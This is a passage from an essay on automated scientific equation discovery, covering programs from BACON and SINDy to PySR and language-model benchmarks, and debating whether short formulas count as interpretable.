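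Later versions of BACON handled more variables by changing one at a time. The program in *The Search for Regularity* (1984), by Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, worked on the pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount N of a gas. It first held T and N fixed and related V to P. Then it changed T and looked for a pattern in the constants that it had just found, and finally it did the same with N. The result amounts to

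PV = 8.32NT + 2271.4N,

with T in degrees Celsius. A reader can rewrite the right-hand side as 8.32N(T + 273), which is zero at −273 °C. This is absolute zero, and it suggests a more natural temperature scale. A network that had learned to predict volumes equally well might imply the same temperature, but nobody could find it just by looking at the parameters.

### Larger languages

BACON assumes that somebody can hold all but two quantities fixed, which is impossible for a lake or the weather. In the 1990s, Džeroski and Todorovski developed programs that learn from observations alone. Their program Lagramge also lets scientists say in advance which equations would make sense. They do this with a grammar, a set of rules for building formulas. For the amount of algae A in a lake, with nutrients N and small grazing animals Z, a simple grammar might be:

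- The rate of change is growth minus loss.
- Growth is c·A·N or c·A·N/(N + c).
- Loss is c·A or c·A·Z.

Each c stands for a separate constant that the program must fit. Two choices for growth and two for loss make four possible equations. One of them is

dA/dt = c₁·A·N/(N + c₂) − c₃·A·Z,

where dA/dt is the rate at which A changes. In this equation, extra nutrients help less and less once they are plentiful, and losses depend on how many grazers there are. The program fits the constants in all four equations and compares the errors. Real grammars allow many more equations, so Lagramge stops at a depth that the user sets.

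A grammar makes the language L explicit, and it can rule out equations with mismatched units. But Lagramge can't find a process that the grammar leaves out. If a virus is killing the algae and the grammar doesn't include it, all four possible equations are wrong, and the program will still return the best of them. Kramer and colleagues add that domain experts may not know formal grammars and so have to write them with computer scientists.

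SINDy, which Steven Brunton and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the grammar with a list of possible terms. For a single quantity x that changes over time, its equation is

dx/dt = Θ(x)ξ.

Θ(x) is the list, which the user chooses, and ξ is a column of coefficients, one for each term. With the list 1, x, x², x³ this means

dx/dt = ξ₀ + ξ₁x + ξ₂x² + ξ₃x³.

SINDy looks for an equation that fits the data with most of its coefficients set to zero. It usually starts with an ordinary fit, deletes the terms whose coefficients are smaller in magnitude than a threshold, refits the rest, and repeats until no more terms drop out. Suppose the first fit to data on a growing population of size x gives dx/dt = 0.02 + 0.97x − 0.48x² − 0.01x³. With a threshold of 0.1, the first and last terms disappear, and the next fit might give dx/dt = x − 0.5x². A reader can see that the population grows almost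 in proportion to its size at first and stops growing at x = 2.

The method is fast because the coefficients enter the equation in a simple way, but its answer can include only terms on the list. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully because the size of a coefficient depends on the units.

Genetic search needs less advance knowledge. It represents a formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or numbers at the ends. In the tree for D × √D, multiplication is at the top, one branch ends in D, and the other leads through a square root to another D. The program starts with many random trees. It changes some at random, swaps branches between others, fits the constants, and keeps the trees that score well. After many rounds, the surviving formulas may fit the data closely.

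PySR, a popular program of this kind by Miles Cranmer, returns the best formula that it has found at each level of complexity. Suppose such a program had to predict P from D for the five planets in the table, using only numbers, multiplication and square roots. Its list might include these four formulas:

| Formula for P | Symbols | Typical error in years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.12 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 2.13 × D | 3 | 0.99 |
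| D × √D | 4 | 0.003 |
| 0.99945 × D × √D | 6 | 0.0006 |

The third formula is Kepler's law, since D³/P² = 1 means that P = D × √D. A person would probably choose it, because the error falls by a factor of more than 300 when the program adds one symbol to the formula above it.

### When a better score gives a worse law

The last formula in the list has about a fifth of the error of Kepler's law, mainly because it fits Jupiter, whose long period dominates the squared errors. In Newton's theory, the correction depends on each planet's mass, but this formula applies roughly Jupiter's correction to every planet, so it makes the Earth's year about five hours too short. Although it is the best predictor in the list for these five planets overall, it is a worse law than the formula above it.

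Wolfram's notebook contains a larger error of this kind. An automatic formula finder, given all eight planets, returned a distance proportional to P^0.7, where Kepler's law has P^(2/3). The exponent is close to Kepler's, as Wolfram says, but the complete formula places Neptune almost exactly right and the Earth at 0.84 of its true distance. The program may have judged formulas by their total error in distance, which would have given the far planets the most weight. When Wolfram used planets of other stars instead, the exponent came out as 0.673.

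A person who picks a formula from PySR's list often looks for an "elbow", the point where a shorter formula would suddenly fit much worse. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, object that this leaves three things to rules of thumb, namely how to measure error, how to measure complexity, and where to find the elbow. They would replace all three with a single number, the description length. For a model m and data 𝒟 it is

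ℒ = −log p(𝒟|m) − log p(m).

Imagine sending the data to a colleague in the shortest possible code. The term −log p(m) is the length of the message that says which formula to use. The term −log p(𝒟|m) is the length of the message that then gives the data, and it is short if the formula already predicts them well. A longer formula must therefore save more in the second message than it costs in the first. With ordinary random noise and many measurements, the total is approximately

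(N/2) log(mean squared error) + ((k + 1)/2) log N − log p(m),

plus a constant, where N is the number of measurements and k is the number of fitted constants in the formula. No one has to choose λ, because both parts have the same unit. AI Feynman 2.0, another well-known program, uses a similar score.

The two best formulas for the planets are Kepler's law and a longer formula with the extra constant 0.99945. The constant improves the score by about 8.1 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits) through the better fit and worsens it by about 0.8 nats through the penalty for an extra constant. To prefer Kepler's law, someone would have to consider the longer formula more than a thousand times less plausible before seeing the data. Five planets are too few for the approximation to be reliable, but having more of them would not remove the underlying problem. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argue that their method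 picks the true model with near certainty as the data grow, but it can only do so if the true model is among the candidates. The correct formula contains the planets' masses, but the table has no column for mass, so the effect of Jupiter's mass is counted as noise.

### Predicting without an equation

Neural operators predict how whole systems change in space and time. Their inputs and outputs are functions. For example, an operator could take the temperatures along a metal bar now and return the temperatures a minute later. Kramer and colleagues list speed and flexibility among the advantages, and mention systems whose equations are too difficult to solve.

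The corresponding law is the heat equation,

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²,

where u is the temperature at position x and α measures how quickly heat spreads through the material. The equation says that a point warms up if it is colder than the average of its immediate surroundings. Someone who has used it for steel can replace α with the value for copper. An operator trained only on steel bars gives its user nothing to replace.

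The two often work together. Researchers commonly train an operator on solutions of an equation they already know, because running the trained network is much faster than solving the equation again. They still have the law. A network can also help find an equation. Kramer and colleagues describe a system that first trained a network on 30 years of positions of the sun, planets and larger moons. The network learned how pairs of bodies interact, which gave symbolic regression an easier problem than the raw positions would have.

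### Adam and Eve

Two robot scientists from King's research group show the difference in purpose outside mathematics. Adam, which the group described in 2009, was the first robot to run its own cycles of forming and testing hypotheses. Biologists knew that certain reactions in baker's yeast needed enzymes, but not which genes encoded them. Adam used a model of yeast metabolism to propose candidate genes, then grew strains that lacked those genes and checked whether they grew as the hypotheses predicted. Its results were statements that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme, which biologists could read, test by hand and use in their own reasoning about yeast.

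Eve, the group's later robot, looked for drugs against tropical diseases such as malaria. It tested some of the compounds in a large collection and fitted a statistical model that related their chemical structure to their effect. It then used the model to choose the most promising compounds to test next, so it could find good candidates without testing the whole collection. The result was a list of compounds, and the statistical model was only a means of finding them. A less readable model would have served better if it had picked better compounds.

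Adam's results were not equations, so a scientific result can be readable without being one. Whether research looks for a law or optimises depends on the question rather than the machine. In later work with Eve, a robot built to find drugs, researchers found that triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient once common in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need. This finding describes how a compound works, which is the sort of result Adam produced.

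### Is equation discovery just another kind of optimisation?

A sceptic could point out that the law problem is itself written as an "argmin", and that nearly every method above minimises a score. SINDy minimises error while using few terms, and PySR evolves formulas that score well.

The history of the field supports the sceptic. By 1984, BACON no longer used its ratio and product rules to fit laws. The user supplied possible forms, such as y = ax + b. The program set each constant to 1, 0 or −1, which gives nine starting points for this form. It then added or subtracted 0.5, later 0.25, and so on, keeping the versions that correlated best with the data at each step. Langley and colleagues call this hill-climbing, a standard term for optimisation by small improvements. Forty years later, Langley still says that scientific discovery and data mining both have to search a large space of candidates,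 and that a numerical score can guide either search. In *LLM-SRBench* (2025), Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues use the word "optimizers" for language models that look for equations.

The sceptic is right about the search. What remains is a difference in the language of the answer and in the test of success.

People choose the language in which a law will be written before the search starts. A grammar or a list of terms excludes most functions, including many that would predict better. A drug developer has no similar reason to prefer molecules with short names.

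A less obvious difference is how success is judged. If a chemist wants the highest yield, a higher yield is better by definition, even if nobody knows the reason for it. A good score is only evidence that a formula is a law. The formula with 0.99945 scores better than Kepler's law, but anybody who knows Newton's theory would reject it. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues, 2023) says that science aims for equations that work in most situations, explain the system, and stay the same across space and time. A good score on one set of data can't establish that an equation does all three.

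The sceptic can reply that optimisers also know their scores are imperfect. A compound that kills parasites in a dish may poison the patient, so drug companies test for toxicity and add the result to the score. Researchers looking for laws could similarly add penalties for inconsistent units, impossible values or conflicts with known theory. Many programs already include some of these penalties.

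A search can optimise for any requirement that someone can state in advance, but people often discover a new requirement by reading the answer. An astronomer who reads D³/P² = k may ask why Jupiter is slightly off, and then ask for a formula that includes mass, which nobody would have put in the original score. Looking for a law therefore differs from optimising mainly in what the community does before and after the search. The statement "The goal is not optimization" is true of the goal but would be misleading as a description of the method.

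### Programs that people can read

Recent systems challenge this answer because they optimise a score and return something readable. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite computer programs and keeps the versions that do better on an automatic test. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method, from 1969, needed 49. Anyone with the right training can read the new procedure and check it by algebra.

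A readable answer is not enough to distinguish law-finding from optimisation. The answer must also state how some quantities depend on others. AlphaEvolve's answer here is readable, but it is an x, a design that scores well, like the chemist's 74 °C. It is a valuable result in mathematics, but it doesn't state how quantities in nature are related.

LLM-SR uses a similar search to address that question. A language model proposes equations as short programs, another routine fits the constants, and the scores go back to the language model, which proposes improvements. King notes that programs can express more than the usual expression trees. LLM-SR also writes comments into the code to help readers follow the equation.

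A programming language creates a new problem because a program can contain almost anything, even a list of the measured values and an instruction to look up the nearest one. Every line of such a program would be readable, but it would only repeat the data, like the old table of Venus's positions. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen language models 118 problems from current research in six disciplines and asked for each answer as a Python program. They therefore rejected lookup tables and formulas with too many fitted constants. Depending on the model, between 0 and 9.3 per cent of the answers on real data failed this check.

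Huang and colleagues also tested separately whether a formula predicted new data and whether it met scientific requirements taken from the published literature. The two results often differed. Among pairs of models that fitted the same problem unequally well, the better-fitting formula was also the more scientifically valid in 53.6 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half, which is little better than chance. When the difference in fit was large, the figure rose to 66.4 per cent.

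In one problem, the models had to describe how readily gold atoms capture neutrons of different energies. The capture rate has a sharp peak, called a resonance. The best-fitting formula, from Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, has a second peak near 47 electronvolts that isn't in the data. A physicist who believed the formula might look for a state of the gold nucleus that doesn't exist.

Another problem shows that formulas with similar scores on the data may make very different predictions outside it. GPT-5.4-mini had 37 measurements of a quantity that describes how electric charge is spread inside a proton. It tried several formulas, all with typical errors of about 0.012 on these measurements. At the far end of the range on which Huang and colleagues would test the answer, the formulas' predictions ran from 0.088 to 1.02. The model submitted a formula that behaved sensibly there. This formula met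 all the scientific requirements but predicted slightly less well than the best published one.

These cases support the distinction between the language an answer is written in and the test of its success. They also show that both need to be enforced. The models wrote readable code in every case, but only further checks showed which programs were acceptable as laws.

### How good are language models at finding equations?

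Any measurement of this has to account for memory, because language models have read physics textbooks. A model that returns Kepler's law from planetary data may simply have recognised the problem. For years, the usual benchmark, or set of test problems, consisted of about a hundred equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Shojaee and colleagues found that on these problems even a small model's error dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which suggests recall, because a real search would improve more gradually.

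One remedy is to hide what the variables mean, as *LLM-ACES* (2026) does by replacing their names with labels such as x₀ and x₁. With the names left in, a language model had recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations exactly, and 17 of 63 equations from a collection about systems that change over time. The paper takes this as a sign of a high degree of recall.

Another remedy is to change the equations. Shojaee and colleagues built 239 problems. For 111, they rearranged a known equation so that one of its inputs became the output. For the other 128, they combined familiar terms with invented ones. For example, a chemical reaction rate might include the unusual term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. The best systems found the right form in 31.5 per cent of the rearranged problems and 28.1 per cent of those with invented terms. These 2025 figures come from models that are now old, such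 as GPT-4o-mini.

NewtonBench goes further and changes the laws of physics. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes it as 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, in which the system chooses its own experiments. In one task, gravity falls with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. With this force, Newton's theory implies that D^2.5/P² is constant, so a system that recited Kepler's law would be wrong. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) scores each answer twice. A language model judges whether the formula has the right form, ignoring the values of the constants, and a calculation measures the prediction error on 5,000 new inputs. The two scores correspond to the law problem and the prediction problem.

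The most informative current figures come from Huang and colleagues (September 2026). In half of their tests, a simulator produced data from a hidden law, which was a published formula with newly invented changes. Language models had to choose experiments and recover the law. OpenAI's GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42 per cent of the problems, while the much older GPT-4o-mini never did. Each model had at most 30 steps per problem and used only medium reasoning effort where that setting existed, so 42 per cent may understate what GPT-6 can do.

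Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models already knew the published formulas, by describing only the inputs and outputs of each problem and asking for the formula. All fourteen models could reproduce it for 11 problems, and none could for 46. On those 46, GPT-6 still recovered 39 per cent of the hidden laws, which is hard to explain by memory. Across all the models, familiarity with the published formula helped them find that part of a law but made almost no difference to whether they found the whole. For instance, all fourteen found the textbook formula for how much light a solution absorbs, but none found the researchers' change to it.

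With real data there is no hidden law to recover, so Huang and colleagues compared the models' formulas with the best published ones. On average, GPT-6 predicted new data about as well as the published formulas. It clearly beat them on 59 per cent of the problems that no model could answer from memory, but on only 36 per cent of those that every model could. This may be because famous formulas leave less room for improvement, or because a model that recalls one stops searching for a better one.

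Figures from different papers are hard to compare because the judge, the language model and the search method all affect the result. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used the problems of Shojaee and colleagues with GPT-5 as the judge, and every method it tested found the right form in less than 10 per cent of cases.

Leaving most of the search to an older program may also work better than leaving all of it to a language model. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), a language model only decided where PySR should look. On the Feynman equations, 95.8 per cent of the combination's predictions were within 10 per cent of the true value, compared with 92.2 per cent for PySR alone and 89.2 per cent for LLM-SR. The results varied a lot from problem to problem, and language models may have memorised the Feynman equations. But the combination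 needed about a twenty-fourth as much text from the language model as LLM-SR did.

Many models now find better formulas than they submit. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini solve each real-data problem several times and then choose among its own answers. In 60 per cent of the groups of five, it passed over a formula that was at least as good as its choice in both fit and scientific validity and better in one of them. GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake with the rising concentration of carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The hidden law was an exponential curve, and the model's instructions were to recover the form of the law, not to aim for the best predictions. It fitted an exponential curve to its data but submitted a quadratic one.

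## Is a short equation already an interpretable one?

Programs such as SINDy and PySR favour short formulas, and researchers often call the results interpretable simply because they are short. This standard is easy to apply, since a computer can count symbols. Rowan and Doostan (2025) argue in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* that it confuses brevity with interpretability. In their view, scientists have interpreted an equation only when they have connected it to physical principles, and a short equation may have no known connection to any.

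### Three meanings in sixteen papers

Rowan and Doostan sorted 16 papers on equation discovery and symbolic regression by what their authors seemed to mean by "interpretable". They found three meanings. The first, sparsity, means that an equation has few terms, built from familiar functions. The second, transparency, means that a reader can easily tell how the model will behave over a wide range of inputs. The third, mechanism, means that a reader knows what the terms stand for physically.

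All 16 papers relied on sparsity, and seven relied on nothing else. Eight also relied on transparency, but only two relied on mechanism. One of those two restricted its program to terms with a known physical meaning.

The count involves some guesswork, because few of the papers define interpretability. The original SINDy paper doesn't discuss it, so Rowan and Doostan infer its position from a comparison with Kepler. They also see a hint of mechanism in a third paper but don't count it in their table. Neither point greatly weakens the finding that sparsity dominates.

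In their review *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, Makke and Chawla (2023) give one of the few explicit definitions of interpretability. They call a model interpretable if someone can succinctly trace how its output follows from its inputs, which they take to mean that the model is a mathematical equation. Their example is the force F between two electric charges q₁ and q₂ at a distance r. The formula F = θ₀ + θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂ + θ₃r is interpretable, since a negative θ₃ means that the force falls with distance. But the true law is F = kq₁q₂/r², and a physicist can see at once that the first formula is wrong, because it allows an electric force on a particle with no charge.

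However, a neural network is also an equation, as Makke and Chawla show by writing one out. Only the word "succinctly" excludes it, so this definition again depends on sparsity.

### A beam and an exam

Rowan and Doostan test the sparsity definition with a thought experiment. An engineer fixes a beam at one end, pushes the other end with a force F and measures how far it moves. A program fits the displacement u with

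u = λ₁F − λ₂F²,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. Suppose λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1. The displacement then rises to 10 at a force of 10 and falls back to zero at a force of 20. The engineer knows that a beam doesn't spring back when someone pushes harder, and so won't trust the formula beyond 10. The engineer also recognises both terms. The first is the ordinary elastic response, and the second reflects the beam's growing stiffness as it bends.

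Now let F be the hours a student spends preparing for an exam, and u the student's result relative to the average. The equation is the same, but nobody knows what the two terms represent. The decline after ten hours might be an accident of the fit, or might mean that tired students do worse. Rowan and Doostan conclude that the engineer could interpret the first equation because of prior knowledge about beams, and that its shortness was not enough. They add that the engineer has learned little of fundamental interest, because the fit only measures the strength of familiar effects.

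The example shows that a short equation can lack a known mechanism, but the exam equation is still much easier to criticise than a neural network. It predicts that a student who doesn't study at all gets exactly the average result, and that everyone who studies for less than 20 hours does better. Unless some students study for more than 20 hours, nobody is below average and almost everybody is above it, which is impossible. A reader can find this fault without any theory of learning, because the equation's behaviour is still transparent without a known mechanism.

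### A short term that nobody recognises

In another thought experiment, a program studies a substance that moves through a fluid. If c is the concentration at position x and time t, the program's equation amounts to

∂c/∂t = −λ₁ ∂c/∂x + λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² + λ₃c − λ₄|∂c/∂x|c.

The first three terms on the right are standard. They describe the current carrying the substance along, the substance spreading out, and a reaction producing more of it in proportion to the amount present. The last term is as short as the others but matches no familiar mechanism. Rowan and Doostan ask the reader to imagine that the equation also predicts new data well.

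A sceptical colleague might dismiss the equation's last term as unphysical. The reply is that anyone who accepts only recognisable terms has ruled out discovery in advance. But if the term is a real discovery, nobody yet knows enough to interpret it.

This is true if interpreting a term means knowing its mechanism. A reader can still see that the term lowers the concentration, and does so fastest where the concentration is high and its gradient is steep. An experimenter could create a sharp boundary in the fluid and check whether the substance disappears faster there. Rowan and Doostan note that the transparency of equations of this kind has limits. A reader can see how fast the concentration is changing at each point, but has to solve the equation to find out what it will be in an hour.

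### A long formula with a clear role

The opposite case comes from published research on elastic materials. When someone deforms a piece of rubber, it stores energy, and engineers call the amount per unit volume the strain energy density, Ψ. A neural network that researchers had trained to keep few connections gave

Ψ = 0.398J + 3.095 log[(1 + e^(−1.356I₂))^1.314 · (1 + e^(0.755I₁))^0.515 · (1 + e^(0.135I₁ − 0.319I₂ − 0.329J))^1.874 + 1] − 6.686.

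J is the ratio of deformed to original volume, and I₁ and I₂ are two other standard measures of deformation. Hardly anyone could tell from this formula how the material behaves. But engineers know exactly what the formula is for, because the theory of elasticity uses a function that relates deformation to stored energy. Rowan and Doostan therefore consider it interpretable, and say it would still be interpretable if the function were a neural network of the most general kind.

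Knowing the formula's role allows some criticism of it. An undeformed piece of material, with J = 1 and I₁ = I₂ = 3, should store no energy. The formula gives about −0.005 for these values, which is close enough to zero. But an engineer could run the same check on a network with a million parameters without reading any of them.

A model's role can also be clear when its content is nonsense. For example, the formula from the planetary network of Vafa and colleagues made gravity proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Everybody knew its intended role in Newton's mechanics, so it seems to be interpretable by the standard that Rowan and Doostan apply to strain energy. They could accept this, since an interpretable model can be false. But someone who knows only what a model's output stands for knows much less than someone who can explain the model's content.

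Kepler's third law, from 1619, is short and easy to use, but nobody knew a mechanism for it until Newton's theory of gravity in 1687. Rowan and Doostan conclude that it was not interpretable until then. They point out that this is awkward for researchers in equation discovery, who often cite Kepler as the model for what their programs do. Scientists likewise knew the gas laws for decades before they could explain them by the motion of molecules.

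The three meanings classify these cases differently:

| Formula | Sparse? | Transparent? | Mechanism or role known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exam | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unfamiliar transport term | Yes | Partly | No |
| Strain energy | No | No | Yes |
| Kepler's third law in 1619 | Yes | Yes | No |

### A definition based on physical principles

Rowan and Doostan propose a definition of interpretability that doesn't mention length. A learned model is interpretable, on their definition, if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model they can derive in this way. The strain-energy formula qualifies as an empirical component. So does G in Newton's law of gravity, a constant whose role physicists know but whose value they have to measure.

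Which principles count as basic depends on the field. An engineer may treat the laws of thermodynamics as basic, while a statistical physicist derives them from the behaviour of particles. For most of the systems Rowan and Doostan have in mind, the conservation of mass, momentum and energy is basic enough. They accept that a formula for a material may therefore be interpretable to an engineer but not to a physicist who wants to derive it from the behaviour of the material's molecules.

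The word "can" raises another problem. If a model is interpretable whenever a derivation exists, Kepler's law was interpretable in 1619, although nobody knew that it was. Rowan and Doostan reject this reading, since they write that an equation *becomes* interpretable when someone can derive it. On their view, however, nobody can tell from a new equation alone whether it will ever become interpretable. Kramer and colleagues leave a similar question open when they require models to be interpretable "in principle".

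### Can a new principle be interpretable?

Rowan and Doostan acknowledge that if interpreting a model means deriving it from basic principles, nobody can interpret the principles themselves. A program that discovered a new basic principle would have found something uninterpretable. Under this definition, interpretable discovery is possible only within what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers work on well-defined problems without changing the fundamental theory.

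They defend this by pointing out that explanations have to stop somewhere. Christiaan Huygens thought gravitational attraction was absurd, and Newton avoided saying what a force really was. Physicists no longer worry about this because long use has made the concept familiar. Rowan and Doostan say that this familiarity takes the place of interpretation.

Combined with the claim that scientific models must be interpretable, this definition wrongly implies that Newton's law of gravity was not scientific in 1687 and still isn't for anyone who treats it as basic. Rowan and Doostan don't draw this conclusion, because they never say that uninterpretable results fall outside science, and they describe compact laws such as Kepler's as clearly of scientific interest. They can therefore keep their definition, but Kramer and colleagues can't use it for their requirement that scientific models be interpretable.

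The consequence does limit equation discovery, since researchers can't promise that a new equation will come with its explanation, but the limit is less severe than it sounds. Neither a program nor a physicist can find a basic principle that older principles already explain. Programs can still find equations that follow from known principles but that nobody has derived, and the unfamiliar transport term might be one of these.

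The appeal to familiarity also weakens the case against neural networks. If physicists could get used to forces they couldn't explain, they might get used to networks as well. Rowan and Doostan concede that scientists may one day treat networks as basic objects of understanding, but say they know of no research community trying to do so.

### Why a short formula still helps

Rowan and Doostan still want researchers to look for short equations. They compare two descriptions of a substance that drifts and spreads in a fluid. One is a short equation with a term for each process, and the other is a deep neural network that gives the same rates of change. If nobody knows the physics yet, neither is interpretable by their definition. However, a physicist might one day derive the short equation from the conservation of mass. Anyone is unlikely to derive the network from a physical principle, because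 it is a long chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and such chains rarely appear in the equations of physics.

A short formula is a better target for a later derivation. Kepler's laws were short, and Newton's derivation of them was important evidence for his mechanics. This is no reason to prefer short formulas for empirical components such as strain energy, which engineers don't expect to derive. Rowan and Doostan doubt that sparsity has much value in such components.

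The argument also relies on history, since physicists have often found that a few simple principles lie behind complicated phenomena. Rowan and Doostan call the expectation that this will continue an article of faith, and warn that it may fail for the systems that complexity science studies. If an ecosystem has no short law, a short formula for it may have no derivation.

### Interpretability as form

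Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" differently, to refer only to a model's form, so Newton's law is equally interpretable whatever the value of G. They use "explainability" for the ability to connect a model with what scientists already know about the subject.

Astronomers use short formulas fitted to simulations to describe how the density of the dark matter around a galaxy changes with distance from the centre. They know how each parameter changes the curve, but can't explain why the curve has this shape. Gambhir and colleagues give these formulas as an example of something interpretable but not fully explained, a description that would also fit Kepler's law in 1619.

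They also imagine that symbolic regression gives a physicist before the 1920s this formula for gravitational energy:

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³.

The second term is new, and the physicist could respond by blaming the program's measure of simplicity, trusting the model less, or suspecting that Newton's theory is incomplete. General relativity produces a correction of this form. Rowan and Doostan would call the new term uninterpretable until somebody derived it. In Gambhir and colleagues' view, the physicist can already interpret it, and has to do so before choosing among these responses.

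Much of this disagreement is about words, since what Rowan and Doostan call interpretation is close to what Gambhir and colleagues call explanation. They do disagree about strain energy, where Rowan and Doostan would accept a completely unreadable network in the right role, while Gambhir and colleagues hold that nobody can explain a model without first interpreting at least part of it. A definition based on form alone also has a weakness, because the beam and exam equations have the same form.

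In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) also sets aside whether a model is right about the world and asks only how people grasp the function that a trained model computes. He finds that they grasp it differently for different kinds of model.

A crop formula such as yield = 1 + 0.005 × rain + 0.02 × fertiliser is a linear model, so a farmer who knows what an extra millimetre of rain does in one field knows what it does in every field. A decision tree might instead predict 2 tonnes if there is less than 300 millimetres of rain, and otherwise 5 tonnes with fertiliser and 4 without. The farmer can't work out the predictions for wet fields from the one for dry fields, and so has to understand how the tree divides up the fields before looking at the numbers. A small tree is easy to understand, but a tree that keeps growing can fit any finite set of data and becomes unreadable.

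Räz then looks at two more flexible kinds of model. Generalised additive models add up one curve for each input. The curves may be complicated, but a reader can plot and study them one at a time. MARS builds its function from straight pieces and allows inputs to interact. To simplify a model, it penalises extra terms and extra breaks between the pieces, but no theory determines how much weight each penalty should have.

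He concludes that interpretability varies along at least four dimensions: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how curved the effect of each input is, and how the inputs interact. Sparsity mostly captures the first two. A model can improve on one dimension and get worse on another, so he doubts anyone can give every model a single score.

He doesn't think this makes the concept useless. Mathematicians prove theorems by many methods and can still check whether a particular proof works. He also requires that people be able to teach their grasp of a model to others and verify that the others have it, so a feeling of understanding is not enough.

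### What people can do with a formula

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tested such a grasp directly in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They generated 1,000 random formulas and put multiple-choice questions about them online. Some questions asked for a result, such as the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28 (about −41). Others asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it ever becomes negative. The 334 respondents each answered eight questions, giving 2,672 answers, and stated their confidence in each one.

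The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and looked for features of a formula that predicted the result. On a scale from 0 to 100, they arrived at

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃.

Here ℓ is the number of symbols, n₁ is the number of operations, n₂ is the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and n₃ measures how deeply these are nested. Adding another variable with a plus sign lowers the score by 0.9 points. Putting a sine inside an existing square root lowers it by 8.6 points, although this adds only one symbol.

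By this score, the nonsensical cos(cos(2.19m₁)) gets at most 65 points, and m₁m₂/(r × r), which is Newton's law without its constant, gets 76. A program that only counted symbols would rank the nonsensical formula higher, because it has five symbols and Newton's has seven.

The score is only a rough guide, because it rests on 73 combinations of features and accounts for about half of the variation. The respondents mostly came from universities and online mathematics forums. The variables in the formulas also had no meaning, so the study measured transparency and could not measure mechanism.

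People also disagree about which formulas are easy to read. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) showed 61 participants pairs of formulas while a program searched for better ones. Participants clicked on the formula they found more interpretable in each pair, and the program learned from their choices to look for formulas that suited them. The learned preferences could differ greatly between people, and participants tended to prefer formulas from their own search to those found with a general measure. The screen also displayed the size of each formula, which may have encouraged some people to choose the shorter one.

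*Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which an expert judged the formulas. Programs had to produce formulas that predicted the next day's COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York State. An infectious-disease researcher then rated each program's best formula for each task from 1 to 5 on the statement "I trust this model". The final ranking combined this rating with accuracy and simplicity. uDSR came first with 5.75 points, ahead of QLattice with 5.21, while PySR came sixth of eight with 4.17. The winner had produced a fairly simple and plausible linear formula with one interaction between variables.

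This was a more realistic test than random formulas, because the expert knew what the variables meant. But there was only one expert, who also saw each formula's accuracy, simplicity score and graphs, and so may have trusted a formula because it was accurate. The published results give only the combined scores, which don't show whether the expert trusted short formulas more. de Franca and colleagues acknowledge that even an expert found it hard to compare the models, since an expert first has to decide what counts as interpretable. They also acknowledge that their measure would rate f(g(h(x))) as simpler than f(x) + h(x)·g(x), although the second may be easier to think about.

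Most developers still judge a formula's interpretability by counting its symbols. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes size as a common proxy for interpretability, though it also lists alternatives that penalise complicated operations. *GESR* (2026) and *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) count the nodes in a formula's tree, and *GENSR* (2026) counts its tokens. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) compare 25 methods on 24 data sets by accuracy, complexity and energy use. Experts still rate some models, and *ERBench* (2026) credits a 2024 benchmark, SRBench++, with introducing such ratings for models of specific subjects. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, a language model rates each formula's interpretability from 0 to 1. This is much easier than asking people, but someone would have to check the ratings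 against what people can do with the formulas.

### Which meaning does communication need?

The argument from communication requires that other researchers be able to use a result, which they can do without knowing the mechanism behind it. Newton could use Kepler's third law as evidence for his theory because he knew what the law meant before anybody could explain it. Researchers also don't need sparsity for its own sake, since a sum of ten simple terms can be easier to use than three nested functions.

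Transparency comes closest, and Gambhir and colleagues list communicating a model's structure and behaviour to others among the reasons to want interpretability rather than explainability. But readers must also know what the symbols stand for and how to measure them. Otherwise they can't tell whether an equation is about beams or exams. People must also be able to share this grasp of the equation, as Räz requires. The 61 participants could reasonably differ about which formulas they liked, but a research community needs its trained members to agree on what a formula implies.

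By this standard, the strain-energy formula only partly qualifies. Engineers can calculate with it and plot its behaviour, but they can't criticise it much just by reading it. The transport equation does better, although Rowan and Doostan rank the two the other way round. They would object that an unexplained term isn't connected to the rest of scientific knowledge. That's true so far, but another laboratory can repeat the experiment with a different fluid and report that λ₄ is zero there.

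## What must a law do to explain and not only predict?

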